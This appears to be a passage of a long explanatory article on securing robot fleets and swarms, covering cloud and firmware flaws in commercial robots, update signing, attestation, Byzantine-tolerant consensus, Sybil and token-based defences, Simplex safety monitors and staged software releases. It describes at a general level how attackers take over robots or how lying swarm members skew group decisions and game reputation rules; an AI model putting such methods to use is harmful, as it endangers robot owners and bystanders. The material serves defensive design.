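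The consequences depend on what the machine can do. A hijacked vacuum cleaner mostly threatens privacy. A reporter for The Verge (2026) describes how Makris took control of a Yarbo robot lawn mower from abroad and drove it toward the reporter until it touched him. Makris claimed he could do the same with every Yarbo robot in the world. He did not try, so the claim is based on what the system would have allowed.

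Robotaxi companies also rely on central services. Waymo's tool for marking a region as blacked out is useful because one message reaches many cars, but that also means a false message could do a lot of damage. No published evidence shows that an outsider could send one.

One advantage of central services is that the maker can repair them as quickly as an attacker can exploit them. DJI and Unitree fixed the flaws in their cloud services without having to find any robots, but the repairs that had to reach firmware were slow.

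### A separate key for each machine

If every robot has its own key, someone who takes one apart gets access to that robot only. Makers can strengthen this by tying the key to the hardware. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) describes two layers of encryption on the G1. The researchers recovered the fixed key for one layer, but the layer tied to the robot's hardware resisted more than 500 attempts. Good encryption in one part of a robot still offers little protection if an attacker can enter through another. The study gave the G1's security a B+ overall, but in the same month Makris and his colleagues published a way to take the robot over by Bluetooth.

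Separate keys also fail if the server issues them carelessly, as Unitree's did, or grants each one too many permissions. Every Shark robot vacuum had its own digital certificate, a kind of electronic ID. But a researcher known as tokay0 found that he could use one vacuum's certificate to send commands to others in the same region of Amazon's cloud, according to Modern Robotics & A.I. He tested this on two vacuums he had bought. Over 24 hours, he counted more than 1.5 million Shark serial numbers in one region, and about 674,000 of those machines sent the kind of reply associated with the command feature. He didn't try to control them, so that figure indicates only how many machines the flaw might have exposed. The maker fixed the flaw on its servers in July 2026.

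The usual remedy is least privilege, which means granting only the minimum access necessary (Fortune, 2026). A vacuum's certificate should work only for that vacuum. Staff accounts are harder to restrict, because somebody has to be able to recall the whole fleet in an emergency. An operator could require a second employee to approve any command sent to more than, say, 50 cars, but this would add delay in an emergency like the San Francisco blackout.

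### Updates that only the maker can issue

A fleet's update system can install new software on every machine, so an attacker who controls it needs no other flaw to take over the fleet. Makers protect the system by digitally signing each update with a private key that never leaves their premises. Each robot checks the signature with a matching public key. The public key can't create signatures, so an attacker who takes a robot apart and extracts the key can't use it to forge an update.

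Encryption alone doesn't protect robots from altered updates. NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), an entry in the US government's database of security flaws, states that outsiders could decrypt Unitree's firmware updates with key material available to them and alter them, and the robot would still accept the altered version. As of February 2026, the flaw appeared to affect all Unitree products on sale, but there was no publicly documented way to get an altered update onto a robot without its owner's knowledge.

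A valid signature shows who issued an update but not whether the update works properly. Each robot will accept a signed update even if it contains a dangerous bug, which is one reason to release updates in stages. Anyone who steals the private key can sign any update, and every machine will install it.

Old updates are also a problem because their signatures remain valid. An attacker could reinstall an old version that has a known flaw, which is called a downgrade attack. A robot can prevent this by refusing any version older than the one it has, but then the operator can't reinstall the previous version as it was if a new one makes the robots behave dangerously. The operator can instead reissue the old software under a new version number and signature, after checking that it contains no known security flaw.

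### Keeping robots on separate networks

Owners can limit who can connect to a robot, even though they can't rewrite its firmware. In 2025, Mayoral-Vilches advised owners of Unitree robots to use isolated Wi-Fi networks and turn off Bluetooth. He admitted that this wasn't simple: "You need to hack the robot to secure it for real."

Separation also works only if nothing dangerous is inside the separate network. TechRadar's *Security of your network is essential to security of your robot* (2026) describes a software flaw in Universal Robots' factory arms that let anyone who could reach a certain service take over the controller. Company firewalls normally block access from the internet, but an infected office computer on the same network could still reach the service. Ghost Robotics' four-legged Vision 60, which armed forces use, had a similar weakness. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that anyone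 on its internal Wi-Fi could steer it without logging in, and that the Spanish advisory on the flaw listed no fix.

A machine that works on the street can't stay on an isolated network because it needs a mobile connection for maps and help. It can also carry an infection past a barrier that stops ordinary network traffic. For example, if a delivery robot travels between a warehouse and an office with separate networks, a Bluetooth worm that infects it in the warehouse can spread to devices in the office, even though no cable or Wi-Fi link connects the two.

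### Checking what software a machine is running

Operators can take infected machines out of service sooner if they can tell which ones are infected. Checking the version number a robot reports doesn't work, because malicious software can report the expected number. Remote attestation lets a device prove what software it has started.

When the robot starts, a small program that nobody can change calculates a fingerprint of the next program before running it. That program does the same for the one after it, and a protected chip records all the fingerprints. Later, the operator's server sends the robot a random number. The chip signs the number together with the fingerprints, using a key that never leaves the chip. The server checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with a list of approved software. Because the number is new each time, an infected robot can't reuse an answer it recorded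 before the infection.

This detects software that an attacker has added to the startup routine, like the kind Makris described. It is much weaker against an attack on a program that is already running. Laflamme's Bluetooth attack corrupted a legitimate program's memory and did not need to change the stored copy, whose fingerprint the chip would have recorded. Approved software can also have vulnerabilities, so every vulnerable G1 would have passed the test before Laflamme's discovery.

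The operator must also decide what to do with a machine that fails. A server can block a suspicious laptop, but a robotaxi that loses its server mid-trip still has to take its passenger somewhere safe. Hamad and Steinhorst argue that vehicles need to be able to respond to attacks on their own, because the connection to a security centre may fail and a central response can take days or weeks. They would also keep the centre, so that what one vehicle detects can help protect the others.

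An automatic response carries its own risk of common-cause failure. Suppose an operator's server withdraws every car whose software fingerprint is not on the approved list, and someone forgets to add the latest release. Every car that has installed that release will fail the check and be withdrawn, even though there was no attack. It would be safer for the server to withdraw a few cars automatically but require a person's approval to withdraw hundreds, though a worm would then have more time to spread.

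## What can a faulty or lying member do to a cooperating group?

A robot can run approved software and still mislead its neighbours, because its sensor may be dirty or an attacker may have taken it over after it started. This affects a swarm immediately, since other robots base their movements on what it sends them. A Byzantine robot is a group member that may send false or inconsistent information, through fault or malice. The term covers both causes because the neighbours usually can't tell them apart. For example, a robot with a dirty sensor looks exactly like one that sends wrong values on purpose (Pacheco, Zhao and colleagues, 2025, *Swarm Oracle*). Malicious robots are nevertheless more dangerous than faulty ones, because they can act together and time their attack to coincide with a fault in another robot.

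### How one constant value moves the whole group

Many swarms agree on a heading or a meeting point by repeated averaging. In each round, every robot sends its current value to its neighbours, then replaces it with the average of its own and theirs. If enough links connect the robots, they all converge on one value without a leader.

Suppose five robots stand along a line and each hears all the others. Four honest ones propose to meet at 10, 11, 12 and 13 metres, while the fifth always proposes 100. In each round, the honest robots change their proposals to the average of all five. After one round, all four propose 29.2 metres. Each further round closes a fifth of the remaining distance to 100, so they pass 90 after ten rounds and reach about 99 after twenty.

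The lying robot pulls the group to its value because it is the only one that never adjusts its value toward the others'. It doesn't need to break into the other robots, and a robot whose sensor has frozen on one reading would have the same effect. A larger group only delays the result. If every robot communicates with every other, the liar needs about three rounds to pull the rest halfway to its value in a group of five, and about 69 rounds in a group of 100.

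### Why agreement can take 3f + 1 members

Computer scientists studied lying members long before robot swarms existed. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport, Shostak and Pease imagined generals camped around a city who communicate only by messenger, some of whom may be traitors. A commander gives an order. All loyal generals must carry out the same order, which must be the commander's if he is loyal. When messages are unsigned, a traitor can say anything, including lies about what others told him. Lamport and his co-authors proved that the generals can then solve the problem only if more than two-thirds of them are loyal. To tolerate f traitors, a group therefore needs at least 3f + 1 members.

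Three drones can't be sure of agreeing on a direction if one of them may be lying. Suppose drone A tells B to go north, but C tells B that A said south. Either C is lying or A gave them different orders, and B can't tell which. Because A may be honest, B must follow A's order and go north. By the same reasoning, C must follow the order it gets from A. If A is the liar and told C to go south, the two honest drones separate.

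A fourth drone solves the problem. The three followers tell each other what they heard from A and go with the majority. If one follower lies, each honest follower still has two true reports out of three. If A lies, all three followers are honest and compare the same three reports, so they reach the same decision.

The proof assumes that every member can reach every other, that messages arrive intact, and that receivers know who sent each message and notice when one is missing. These assumptions often fail for moving robots with short-range radios.

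Unforgeable signatures remove the two-thirds limit, because C could no longer misquote A. The limit returns if robots can't tell a late message from one that was never sent. But a valid signature doesn't make a message true, and a captured robot usually still has its key.

### Discarding the extremes

Robots that average their values can protect themselves without finding out who is lying. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, analysed a rule called W-MSR, for Weighted-Mean-Subsequence-Reduced. The designer chooses F, the number of liars to guard against. In every round, each robot takes these steps:

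  1. It collects its neighbours' values and sorts them.
  2. Of the values above its own, it discards the F highest, or all of them if there are fewer than F. It does the same with the F lowest values below its own.
  3. It averages what remains, including its own value, and adopts the result.

The robot at 12 has neighbours that report 10, 11, 13 and 100, with F = 1. If it averaged all five values, it would get 29.2. Under W-MSR, it discards 100 from above and 10 from below, then averages 11, 12 and 13 to get 12. Discarding the honest value of 10 has little effect here because the honest values are close together.

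Setting F higher for safety can stop a robot from updating its value. With F = 2, the same robot discards all four of its neighbours' values and stays at 12. It can't change its value until at least three of the four are on the same side of 12.

LeBlanc and colleagues proved that if F is large enough, the honest robots' values never leave the range spanned by their starting values. In a simulation with 14 members, one liar drove the others out of that range when they used plain averaging but not when they used W-MSR. LeBlanc and colleagues note that the liar could still have drawn the group to any value within the range by starting at that value and never changing it. So the rule protects a swarm well when its honest sensors roughly agree, but much less when they differ widely.

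### What happens when robots drift apart

Staying within a safe range doesn't guarantee agreement. LeBlanc and colleagues describe eight members in two groups of four, where each member hears everyone in its own group and two members of the other. Each group starts with a single shared value, different from the other group's. With F = 2, every member discards the two values from the other group as extremes, so no member ever changes its value, even though none is lying. This network is very well connected by the usual measure, since an opponent would have to remove five members to split it.

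LeBlanc and colleagues therefore introduced a different measure, network robustness. A network is r-robust if, for any two separate groups of members, at least one group contains a member with r or more neighbours outside its own group. If r is at least F + 1, that member can discard F values and still keep at least one from outside its group.

When some members may be liars, one member with enough neighbours outside its group isn't enough, because that member may itself be a liar. The main theorem covers a fixed network with up to F liars, each of which sends the same false value to all its neighbours, as a radio broadcast does. W-MSR then brings the honest members to agreement, whatever values they start with, if and only if the network is (F + 1, F + 1)-robust. This means that for every two separate groups in the network, either all the members of one group have at least F + 1 neighbours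 outside it, or at least F + 1 members across the two groups have that many neighbours outside their own group.

If every member hears every other, this condition requires only 2F + 1 members, fewer than in the Byzantine generals problem, because a liar that broadcasts must tell everyone the same thing. If liars can tell different members different things, the network of honest members must instead be (F + 1)-robust. When every member hears every other, that requires 3F + 1 members, the same as in the generals problem.

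*Formally verified asymptotic consensus in robust networks* (2022) gives a computer-checked proof of agreement under W-MSR. Preparing it revealed imprecise logic in the main theorem and several gaps in the original proof, so results that only people have checked deserve some caution.

Movement can destroy robustness quickly. When the fifty drones over the burnt forest fly close together, each may hear dozens of others. To search efficiently they spread out, perhaps into a square grid in which each drone hears only its nearest neighbour on each side. If the grid is divided down the middle, each drone along the dividing line has only one neighbour in the other half, and with F = 1 it may discard the value that neighbour sends. If the drones were agreeing on a heading, the two halves could then fly off in different directions, breaking the remaining links and making the split permanent.

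A temporary loss of robustness does less damage. The honest members of a changing network can reach agreement if the network keeps regaining robustness within a fixed number of rounds. When LeBlanc and colleagues repeated their 14-member simulation with about half of the links missing in nine rounds out of ten, the honest members still agreed, but more slowly.

Drones could try to check their own robustness and close up when it falls, but LeBlanc and colleagues knew of no efficient way to check an arbitrary network. Testing every pair of groups would take about 2.4 million checks for 14 members and more than 10²³ for 50. It's easier to follow rules that preserve robustness. For example, a newcomer that receives messages from at least 2F + 1 existing members leaves the condition intact. For groups that follow leaders, *Maintaining Strong r-Robustness in Reconfigurable Multi-Robot Networks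 using Control Barrier Functions* (2024) proposes limits on each robot's movement that keep a related measure above a chosen level without forcing the group into a fixed formation. Any such limit reduces how far the robots can spread out, so a search swarm covers less ground.

### One robot that poses as many

W-MSR and majority votes count members, so they rely on each robot having one identity. In a Sybil attack, one machine poses as many. If W-MSR is set to tolerate one faulty member (F = 1) and a liar sends the same false value under six names, its neighbours discard one of the six and include the other five in their average. *Security in Swarm Robotics* adds that robots in a swarm often have no individual identity, so nobody can check a name against a list.

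A group based at MIT developed a defence that uses the direction of radio signals and tested it with two quadcopters and ten ground robots (Gil, Kumar and colleagues, 2015, *Guaranteeing Spoof-Resilient Multi-Robot Networks*). The quadcopters had to place themselves as close as possible to the ground robots, which reported their positions by Wi-Fi. An attacker could invent extra ground robots to draw the quadcopters away from the real ones.

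A Wi-Fi signal reaches a quadcopter both directly and by bouncing off walls and furniture. Its strength from each direction forms a kind of fingerprint that depends on the sender's location and is hard for the sender to fake. Measuring this fingerprint normally takes an array of antennas too bulky for a small drone. Gil and colleagues used two antennas and had the quadcopter turn on the spot, so they could take measurements from many positions in succession.

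The quadcopter then gives every ground robot a confidence score between 0 and 1. The score falls if the signal doesn't come from the direction of the claimed position, or if another robot has the same fingerprint. In the positioning task, a low score reduces a robot's influence without excluding it. An attacker can't avoid detection by changing its transmitting power for each false name, because the method uses the ratio between the signals at the two antennas, and a change in power affects both equally.

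The table compares this method with an older one that looks only at signal strength.

| Attacker's behaviour | Fakes caught, by direction | Honest robots flagged, by direction | Fakes caught, by strength | Honest robots flagged, by strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stands still | 96.3% | 3.0% | 81.5% | 9.1% |
| Moves | 96.3% | 6.1% | 85.2% | 6.1% |
| Varies its power | 100% | 3.0% | 74.1% | 27.3% |

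In 12 runs of the positioning task, the quadcopters ended an average of 3.77 metres from their best positions without the defence and 0.02 metres with it. In a delivery task, a quadcopter that visited every reported customer would have flown about 42 metres. With the defence it flew about 12 metres, compared with about 11 if it had known which customers were real.

MIT's *Security for Multirobot Systems* (2017) misleadingly states that the method works even when an attack has infiltrated 75% of the robots. The 75% were false names that an attacker had invented, not actual robots. A captured robot has a genuine fingerprint of its own, so an attacker who controlled three-quarters of the actual robots could pass the test.

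The method also works better indoors. In a chamber whose walls absorb reflections, an honest robot in line with the attacker had almost the same fingerprint, and the quadcopter distrusted it. The robot's score recovered when it and the attacker were about 3 degrees apart. For drones 100 metres away in open air, 3 degrees is about five metres, so the method could have trouble with a swarm flying in close formation. Gil and colleagues also assumed that the quadcopters were honest. *Lightweight Sybil-Resilient Multi-Robot Networks by Multipath Manipulation* (2019) criticises radio methods that need several antennas and proposes a robot with one antenna and small tags that reflect other robots' signals in turn.

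### Robots that pay to report

Another approach gives each robot a stock of influence that it can lose. Volker Strobel and colleagues at the Université Libre de Bruxelles had robots maintain a blockchain, a list of records that every robot copies. Each block of records contains a fingerprint of the block before it, so nobody can change an old entry unnoticed. The robots all run a program called a smart contract on these records, and because the records are the same, every robot gets the same result.

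*Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* (Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes and extends Strobel's experiment. Robots drive over a floor of black and white tiles and estimate what share is white. To submit an estimate, a robot must deposit tokens. Robots whose estimates are close to the group's shared estimate earn tokens, and the others earn nothing. A persistent liar eventually runs out of tokens and can no longer submit estimates.

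Zakir, Strobel and colleagues showed in simulation how liars can get round this. The true share was 25%, and the smart contract accepted any estimate within 10 percentage points of the shared one. Because everybody could read that rule, "smart" liars reported 9 points below the current shared estimate, which kept them within the limit and dragged the estimate towards zero. Once the estimate falls below 15%, the contract rejects an honest report of 25%. In another simulation, half the robots lied from the start, and honest robots that joined later couldn't correct the estimate because the contract rejected their reports.

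Alternatively, the robots can vote on whom to expel. Each robot lists the robots it accuses, using its own method, which the others can't read. The contract expels any robot named on at least half of the lists. A newcomer can vote only after it has contributed a set number of valid estimates.

The hardest test began with 12 honest robots. Two liars joined at each of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 minutes, and two more joined for every robot expelled. When newcomers needed ten valid estimates before voting, liars at one point made up 80% of the swarm, but the honest robots still controlled the vote. No new liars arrived in the last 15 minutes, and the liars' share fell below a third. When newcomers needed only one valid estimate, the liars sometimes voted out every honest robot. Expelling too many honest robots can also stop the blockchain from producing new blocks, which prevents any further expulsions.

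Zakir and colleagues repeated this test with eight physical robots, and the numbers of robots and liars changed much as they had in simulation. They ran each of four settings only once on the physical robots, so the result is more a demonstration than a measurement. Their experiments also limited how fast newcomers could join, and they count this limit as the protection against Sybil attacks. An open swarm in the field would need some way to enforce it.

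### Twelve physical robots under attack

Pacheco and colleagues ran a much larger physical test, with 200 trials totalling over 22 hours. Twelve small wheeled robots had to agree on the colour of a landmark marked "valuable", while two other landmarks served as distractions. Up to four of the twelve robots attacked. Some reported the wrong landmarks as valuable, some refused to report, some did both, and some used their bodies and blue lights to obstruct the other robots' cameras.

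To report, a robot deposits a fixed share of its tokens, and the group decides once the deposits behind a proposal pass two-thirds of the possible total. If the threshold were 80%, attackers with a quarter of the tokens could block every decision by staying silent. If it were 50%, attackers with just over a quarter could form a majority among the robots that had reported and push through a false result. A two-thirds threshold protects against both, as long as attackers hold no more than a third of the tokens. Since influence depends on tokens, an attacker gains nothing by inventing extra identities.

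In the physical trials, the robots rejected every false proposal from the attackers. One or two attackers lengthened the time to agreement by less than half, but three or four lengthened it sharply. With four silent attackers, the group depended on nearly all of the other eight robots to reach agreement, and any of those might be stuck behind an obstacle.

Longer simulated runs, all with four attackers, tested whether the group could recover. After each agreement, the system takes the deposits of robots that voted against the majority and issues new tokens to those that voted with it, so liars and silent members both lose influence. The average time to an agreement fell from 6 minutes to 3.7, and the number of reports fell from 22 to 13. But in 5 of 400 runs, the attackers ended up with more than 60% of the tokens. They started with a third of the tokens, so a mistake by one honest robot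 was enough for them to win a vote and receive more tokens. Pacheco and colleagues left these five runs out of their graphs because they were beyond the system's design limit, so the recovery figures cover only the other 395.

The robots that physically blocked others were harder to punish. Three or four of them could form a wall in front of the landmark, which delayed agreement as much as combining silence with false reports, but they lost tokens more slowly. The blockchain records messages but does not directly record which robots are blocking the way.

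Delay limits what a blockchain can do for a swarm. The physical robots added a block about every ten seconds, and in that time two drones approaching each other at 20 metres per second cover 200 metres. A blockchain can settle what belongs on a shared map or who may join the swarm, but it is far too slow to prevent collisions. Communication is more manageable. Robots pass reports to neighbours within about 15 centimetres, the number of reports grows in proportion to the number of robots, and each robot can delete old records. Pacheco and colleagues cite earlier work with 8 to 24 robots, and up to 120 in simulation, that supports this. *Partition-Tolerant and Byzantine-Tolerant Decision-Making for Distributed Robotic Systems with IOTA and ROS 2* (2022) repeats a warning that blockchains can still be hard to run on machines with little computing power.

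The two-thirds rule and W-MSR also behave differently when a swarm splits. If twelve robots with equal tokens separate into two groups of six, neither group can reach the two-thirds threshold, so neither can decide anything until they meet again. Under W-MSR, each group may settle on its own value and continue. Waiting is usually better for a shared map, but it may not be for drones that need a common heading immediately.

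### The truthful robot that nobody believes

The value of 100 in the W-MSR example could be true. If the numbers are air temperatures, it might come from the only drone that has flown over a fire. Its neighbours would still discard the report, because the rule uses only the size of the number. With F = 1, a second drone must see the fire before the neighbours take either high reading into account. In general, F + 1 robots must see a danger before the others respond, so each additional liar that a swarm can tolerate raises the number of honest robots needed to give a warning.

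In the tile experiments, the swarm expelled some honest robots. Zakir and colleagues had arranged the white tiles in two corners, so a robot that had mostly driven through one of them gave an accurate but unusual estimate. The swarm expelled more honest robots when liars stayed close to the average. Uneven surroundings are normal outside a laboratory, and a swarm's usefulness often depends on one member finding what the others have missed.

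Part of the problem is that warnings should not be averaged. Even without a filter, the robot at 12 would have ended up at 29.2, which matches neither the fire nor the cool air around it. A designer can separate warnings from ordinary values and have the swarm send another robot to check. Pacheco's robots did something similar when they searched for landmarks that others had reported. If checking takes two minutes of flying time, and a missed fire would destroy a drone with 1,000 minutes of useful work left, checking is worthwhile whenever the warning has more than a 1 in 500 chance of being true.

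If each warning sends a drone on a two-minute check, a liar could keep two drones permanently occupied by raising a false alarm every minute. The swarm could demand a deposit for each warning and return it when a second drone confirms the danger. A liar would then lose a deposit with each false alarm, but an honest drone would also lose its deposit if the danger had passed by the time the second one arrived.

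## Which designs keep one failure from spreading?

Deposits and message filters limit the damage from false reports, but not from a faulty software update or a failed server. Other designs keep many kinds of failure from spreading, including some that nobody has predicted. One works inside each machine, and most of the rest change what the machines share.

### A simple controller that can take over

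In runtime assurance, a simple, checked monitor takes control from a complex controller when the machine nears a safety limit. Many current designs build on the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha developed.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with two programs that sort a list. One is slow but proven correct, and the other is fast but too complicated to verify. The fast program can rearrange the list but can't add, delete or change any item. The system then checks whether the list is in order, which is much quicker than sorting it. If the fast program's answer is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the final list is always correct.

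Steering commands are harder to check because the correct command is often unknown. Simplex therefore uses a weaker test. The monitor predicts where a command would take the machine and rejects it if the simple controller might be unable to recover from there. It allows any other command, even a poor one. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, describes this as a way of combining the safety of one algorithm with the features of another.

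The Boeing 777 has a similar arrangement. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft, while its secondary controller uses the older and simpler control laws of the Boeing 747. Sha writes that the normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions the secondary one can handle.

The simple controller has to run on time and work despite every fault the designers planned for. Faults in the complex software also must not be able to corrupt it. This last condition matters for security too, because an attacker who takes full control of a robot's main computer, as Laflamme did with the Unitree G1, could switch off a monitor running on the same computer. A monitor on its own hardware is better protected, but it adds cost, weight and power use.

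### Braking before the last safe moment

Suppose a robotaxi is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) towards a stationary lorry that its driving software has missed. The distance it needs to stop is

v · t + v² / (2a)

where v is its speed, a is its deceleration and t is the time before the brakes take hold. If the car slows by 6 metres per second every second, braking alone takes 18.75 metres. If the brakes also take 0.3 seconds to respond and the monitor checks the road every 0.1 seconds, t can be as long as 0.4 seconds, which adds 6 metres. The monitor therefore has to brake if the lorry is less than 24.75 metres away, because by the next check it may be too late.

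A monitor that allowed only for the 18.75 metres of braking would act too late, and the car would hit the lorry at 26 km/h or more. The distance needed also depends on the road surface. On ice, where the car might slow by only 2 metres per second each second, braking alone would take 56 metres.

The monitor's own sensor can be wrong too. If it measures every distance as 5 metres too long, the car will hit the lorry at between 23 and 28 km/h, even though the monitor follows its rule exactly. A designer who knows about this error can add 5 metres to the threshold. But no margin helps if the sensor misses the lorry, as the lidar missed the inflatable car in the test by Sato and colleagues. The car would then hit the lorry at full speed. If the sensor detects an obstacle that isn't there, the monitor stops the car unnecessarily.

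### Tests on a delivery robot and simulated cars

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, tested a Simplex design on a wheeled robot meant for tasks such as delivering parcels. The robot had to stay within one metre of its path. Before the test, they calculated the positions and headings from which a simple path-following controller was certain to bring the robot back. During the test, a monitor predicted the robot's position and switched to the simple controller if the robot was about to leave that region.

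In an idealised simulation, Jäger and colleagues made the main controller steer the wrong way for three seconds. The monitor looked one control step (0.05 seconds) ahead, and the robot stayed within the limit in all 4,000 runs. On the physical robot, the same look-ahead let it stray by as much as 11.4 metres. When the monitor looked ten steps ahead, the robot still broke the limit three times in one setup, by up to 11 centimetres. When it looked 15 steps (0.75 seconds) ahead, the robot stayed within 0.69 metres of its path in every setup.

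The simple controller took over only 70 times in the runs with 15 steps, which is too few to rule out an occasional failure. The original calculation left out effects such as wheel slip and slow motors, so the researchers had to find a safe look-ahead by trial and error. An operator would probably have to repeat this for a heavier load or a different surface.

The monitor used little computing time, averaging 0.03 milliseconds in each 50-millisecond control cycle and taking 4.1 milliseconds at worst. Jäger and colleagues also used it to supervise a neural network that had learned to drive from human demonstrations. In three runs on an urban test track, the simple controller took over from the network about once per run, for roughly a second at most.

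The simple controller can also intervene without taking over completely. A safety filter changes an unsafe command as little as possible, while a blending design shifts control gradually. Jäger and colleagues found drawbacks in both. A filter can switch rapidly on and off near the limit, which wears out the motors, and its calculation may not finish in time. Blending is smoother, but it is hard to prove safe because conflicting commands can cancel each other out.

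*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) tested an obstacle monitor in simulated cars. The monitor uses lidar and a simple geometric method that is guaranteed to detect any obstacle tall enough for its distance, as long as the lidar works. When the main software missed an obstacle in the car's lane, the car crashed in all ten runs without the monitor and in none with it. The study also found that too much caution is a problem.

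They then placed the missed obstacle beside the lane, where it was harmless. The car finished its route every time without a monitor, but with the basic monitor it made an emergency stop in nine of ten runs. An improved monitor also used the main software's estimate of the lane's position, so the car could coast past most obstacles outside the lane. This raised completed routes from one to seven.

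Safety engineers normally forbid a monitor from using information from the software it supervises. Bansal and colleagues showed that their exception to this rule keeps the original guarantee if the borrowed information doesn't feed into the function that the monitor checks. If the obstacle detector and the monitor shared a faulty image-processing step, they could miss the same obstacle. The guarantee also assumes that the sensors never fail and that obstacles don't move towards the car, so it doesn't cover a lidar attack or a pedestrian who steps into the road.

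A monitor in each car also can't assess how a stop affects the rest of the fleet. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that this kind of safety checking mainly covers things like collisions and staying on the road, and proposes checking whether the vehicle can still complete its task. Even that check would not have prevented the Wuhan jam, where the danger came from about 100 cars stopping at once.

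### Releasing software in stages

A monitor limits what faulty software can do in one car. Operators can also limit how many cars receive that software by releasing updates in stages. They install an update on a few cars first, watch them, and continue only if nothing goes wrong.

Suppose an operator has 4,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day. A new update runs on 40 cars on the first day, 400 on the second and all of them on the third. The table shows, for each day, the chance that a fault will appear at least once.

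| Day | Cars with the update | Fault that appears once in 200 hours of driving | Fault that appears once in 20,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 86% | 2% |
| 2 | 400 | Almost 100% | 18% |
| 3 | 4,000 | Almost 100% | 86% |

Staging works well against the more frequent fault. If all 4,000 cars received the update at once and the operator needed two hours to recognise the problem and stop it, the fleet would have about 40 failures. If only 40 cars received it at first, the first failure would come after about five hours on average, and another 0.4 failures would be expected in the next two hours. The other 3,960 cars would never receive the fault.

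The rarer fault will probably get past the first two stages and then cause about two failures a day across the fleet. A longer first stage would help, but 40 cars would take 50 days on average to encounter this fault once. The choice of cars also matters, because a fault triggered by flooding would not appear in 40 cars in a dry city.

Some problems appear only when most of the fleet has the software. For example, Waymo's requests to confirm dark traffic lights caused trouble only when hundreds of cars sent them at once, so a trial on 40 cars would almost certainly have gone well. To find such a problem in advance, an operator has to simulate the whole fleet and its support staff.

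The strongest evidence for releasing updates in stages comes from ordinary computers. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers around the world and withdrew it after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines. CrowdStrike then said it would release such updates in stages.

### When a security patch can't wait

Staging is riskier when the update fixes a security flaw, because the cars still waiting for it remain open to attack. In the example above, staging leaves most of the cars unpatched for two extra days. Suppose a patch has a 5% chance of containing a serious fault that the first two stages would catch, and that a faulty patch and a successful attack would do equal harm to the fleet. Staging then reduces the expected harm only if the chance of a successful attack during those two days is below about 5%.

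If attackers have a 0.2% chance of success each day, the delay adds a risk of about 0.4%, and staging is clearly better. If the flaw is public and the daily chance is 10%, the delay adds 19%, and the operator should patch every car at once. The two choices are equally risky at a daily chance of about 2.5%. Nobody knows these numbers well, so the operator has to judge how close attackers are to using the flaw.

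Shorter stages reduce the conflict. Running the patch on 400 cars for one hour gives as many hours of driving as running it on 40 cars for a ten-hour day, but it puts ten times as many cars at risk from a faulty patch. The fleet operator can also have the attack blocked outside the cars while it tests the patch. Sprint, the mobile carrier for the hacked Jeeps, blocked that attack on its network.

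### Separate services and spare staff

Dividing a fleet into groups with their own servers, accounts and staff limits how far an outage or an intruder can reach. Suppose 4,000 cars depend on one server system that has a 1% chance of failing in any month. If the operator divides them into eight groups of 500, each with its own equally reliable system, at least one group loses service in about 8% of months. Either way, an average of 40 cars lose service each month.

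The division still helps if 4,000 stopped cars do more than eight times as much harm as 500. They probably would, because that many cars would overwhelm support staff and block one another and the tow trucks. If the harm grows with the square of the number of stopped cars, the division reduces the average harm to an eighth.

The groups can't share a login service or map supplier, because a failure there would still stop every car. The operator also has to choose how to group the cars. Grouping them by district confines a failure to one district but may fill it with stopped cars. If each group is spread across the city, a failure leaves fewer stopped cars on each street but affects the whole city.

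Separate groups also limit the damage from a stolen account or key. *A Zero Trust approach to autonomous systems of systems security*, from the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre in the United Arab Emirates, advises designers to assume that an attacker has already got in and to limit the "blast radius". Several independent barriers should protect the system if one key or component is compromised. The principles are sound, but the paper does not measure how much they would reduce the damage.

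Separate support teams need more staff than one shared team. In the earlier example, ten small teams would need a combined capacity of 200 requests a minute, while one large team serving the same cars would need 130. The small teams could lend each other staff to reduce the total needed, but a disaster in one district might then occupy every team's staff. Limiting lending to, say, a quarter of each team's capacity keeps most of the separation.

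Any team also needs a reserve of staff for events that make many machines request help at once. Keeping trained people on call costs less than keeping them at their desks. If on-call staff had raised capacity from 20 requests a minute to 30 after the first 15 minutes of the invented blackout, the queue would have peaked at 60 cars instead of 220 and cleared ten minutes later. This works only if those people can get online during the emergency.

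### Limiting the number of machines in one area

An operator can also limit how many machines work in one area, so that crews can clear them if they get stuck. If crews can remove r machines an hour, the operator wants all of them gone within h hours, and a bad event strands a share s of the machines, the area can hold at most

r · h / s

machines. With crews that remove 20 cars an hour, a target of one hour and an event that strands 5% of the cars, the limit is 400. If the event strands every car, as a lost connection might if all the cars respond by stopping, the limit falls to 20.

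A limit alone can't protect against the worst failures, because no robotaxi company could serve a large city with 20 cars. Software that lets most cars reach the roadside without help reduces s, which allows a larger fleet. Limits also inconvenience passengers most at busy times, such as after a fireworks show, when demand and the risk of a jam are both high.

Swarms face a similar trade-off in how far apart the drones fly. Yao and colleagues suggested that crowding may make a swarm easier to attack. However, spacing the drones widely can break the radio links they need to reach agreement.

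### Do independently written programs fail together?

All these measures leave the machines with the same software and therefore the same bugs. Diversity means using different software or hardware so that one design error can't affect everything. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the result most versions give. If each of three versions is wrong on one input in 1,000, and their mistakes are independent, two or more will be wrong together on only about three inputs in a million.

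Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently, and reported the experiment in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). At two American universities, 27 students each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system from the same specification. The program had to judge from radar points whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 acceptance tests, and Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on the same million random inputs.

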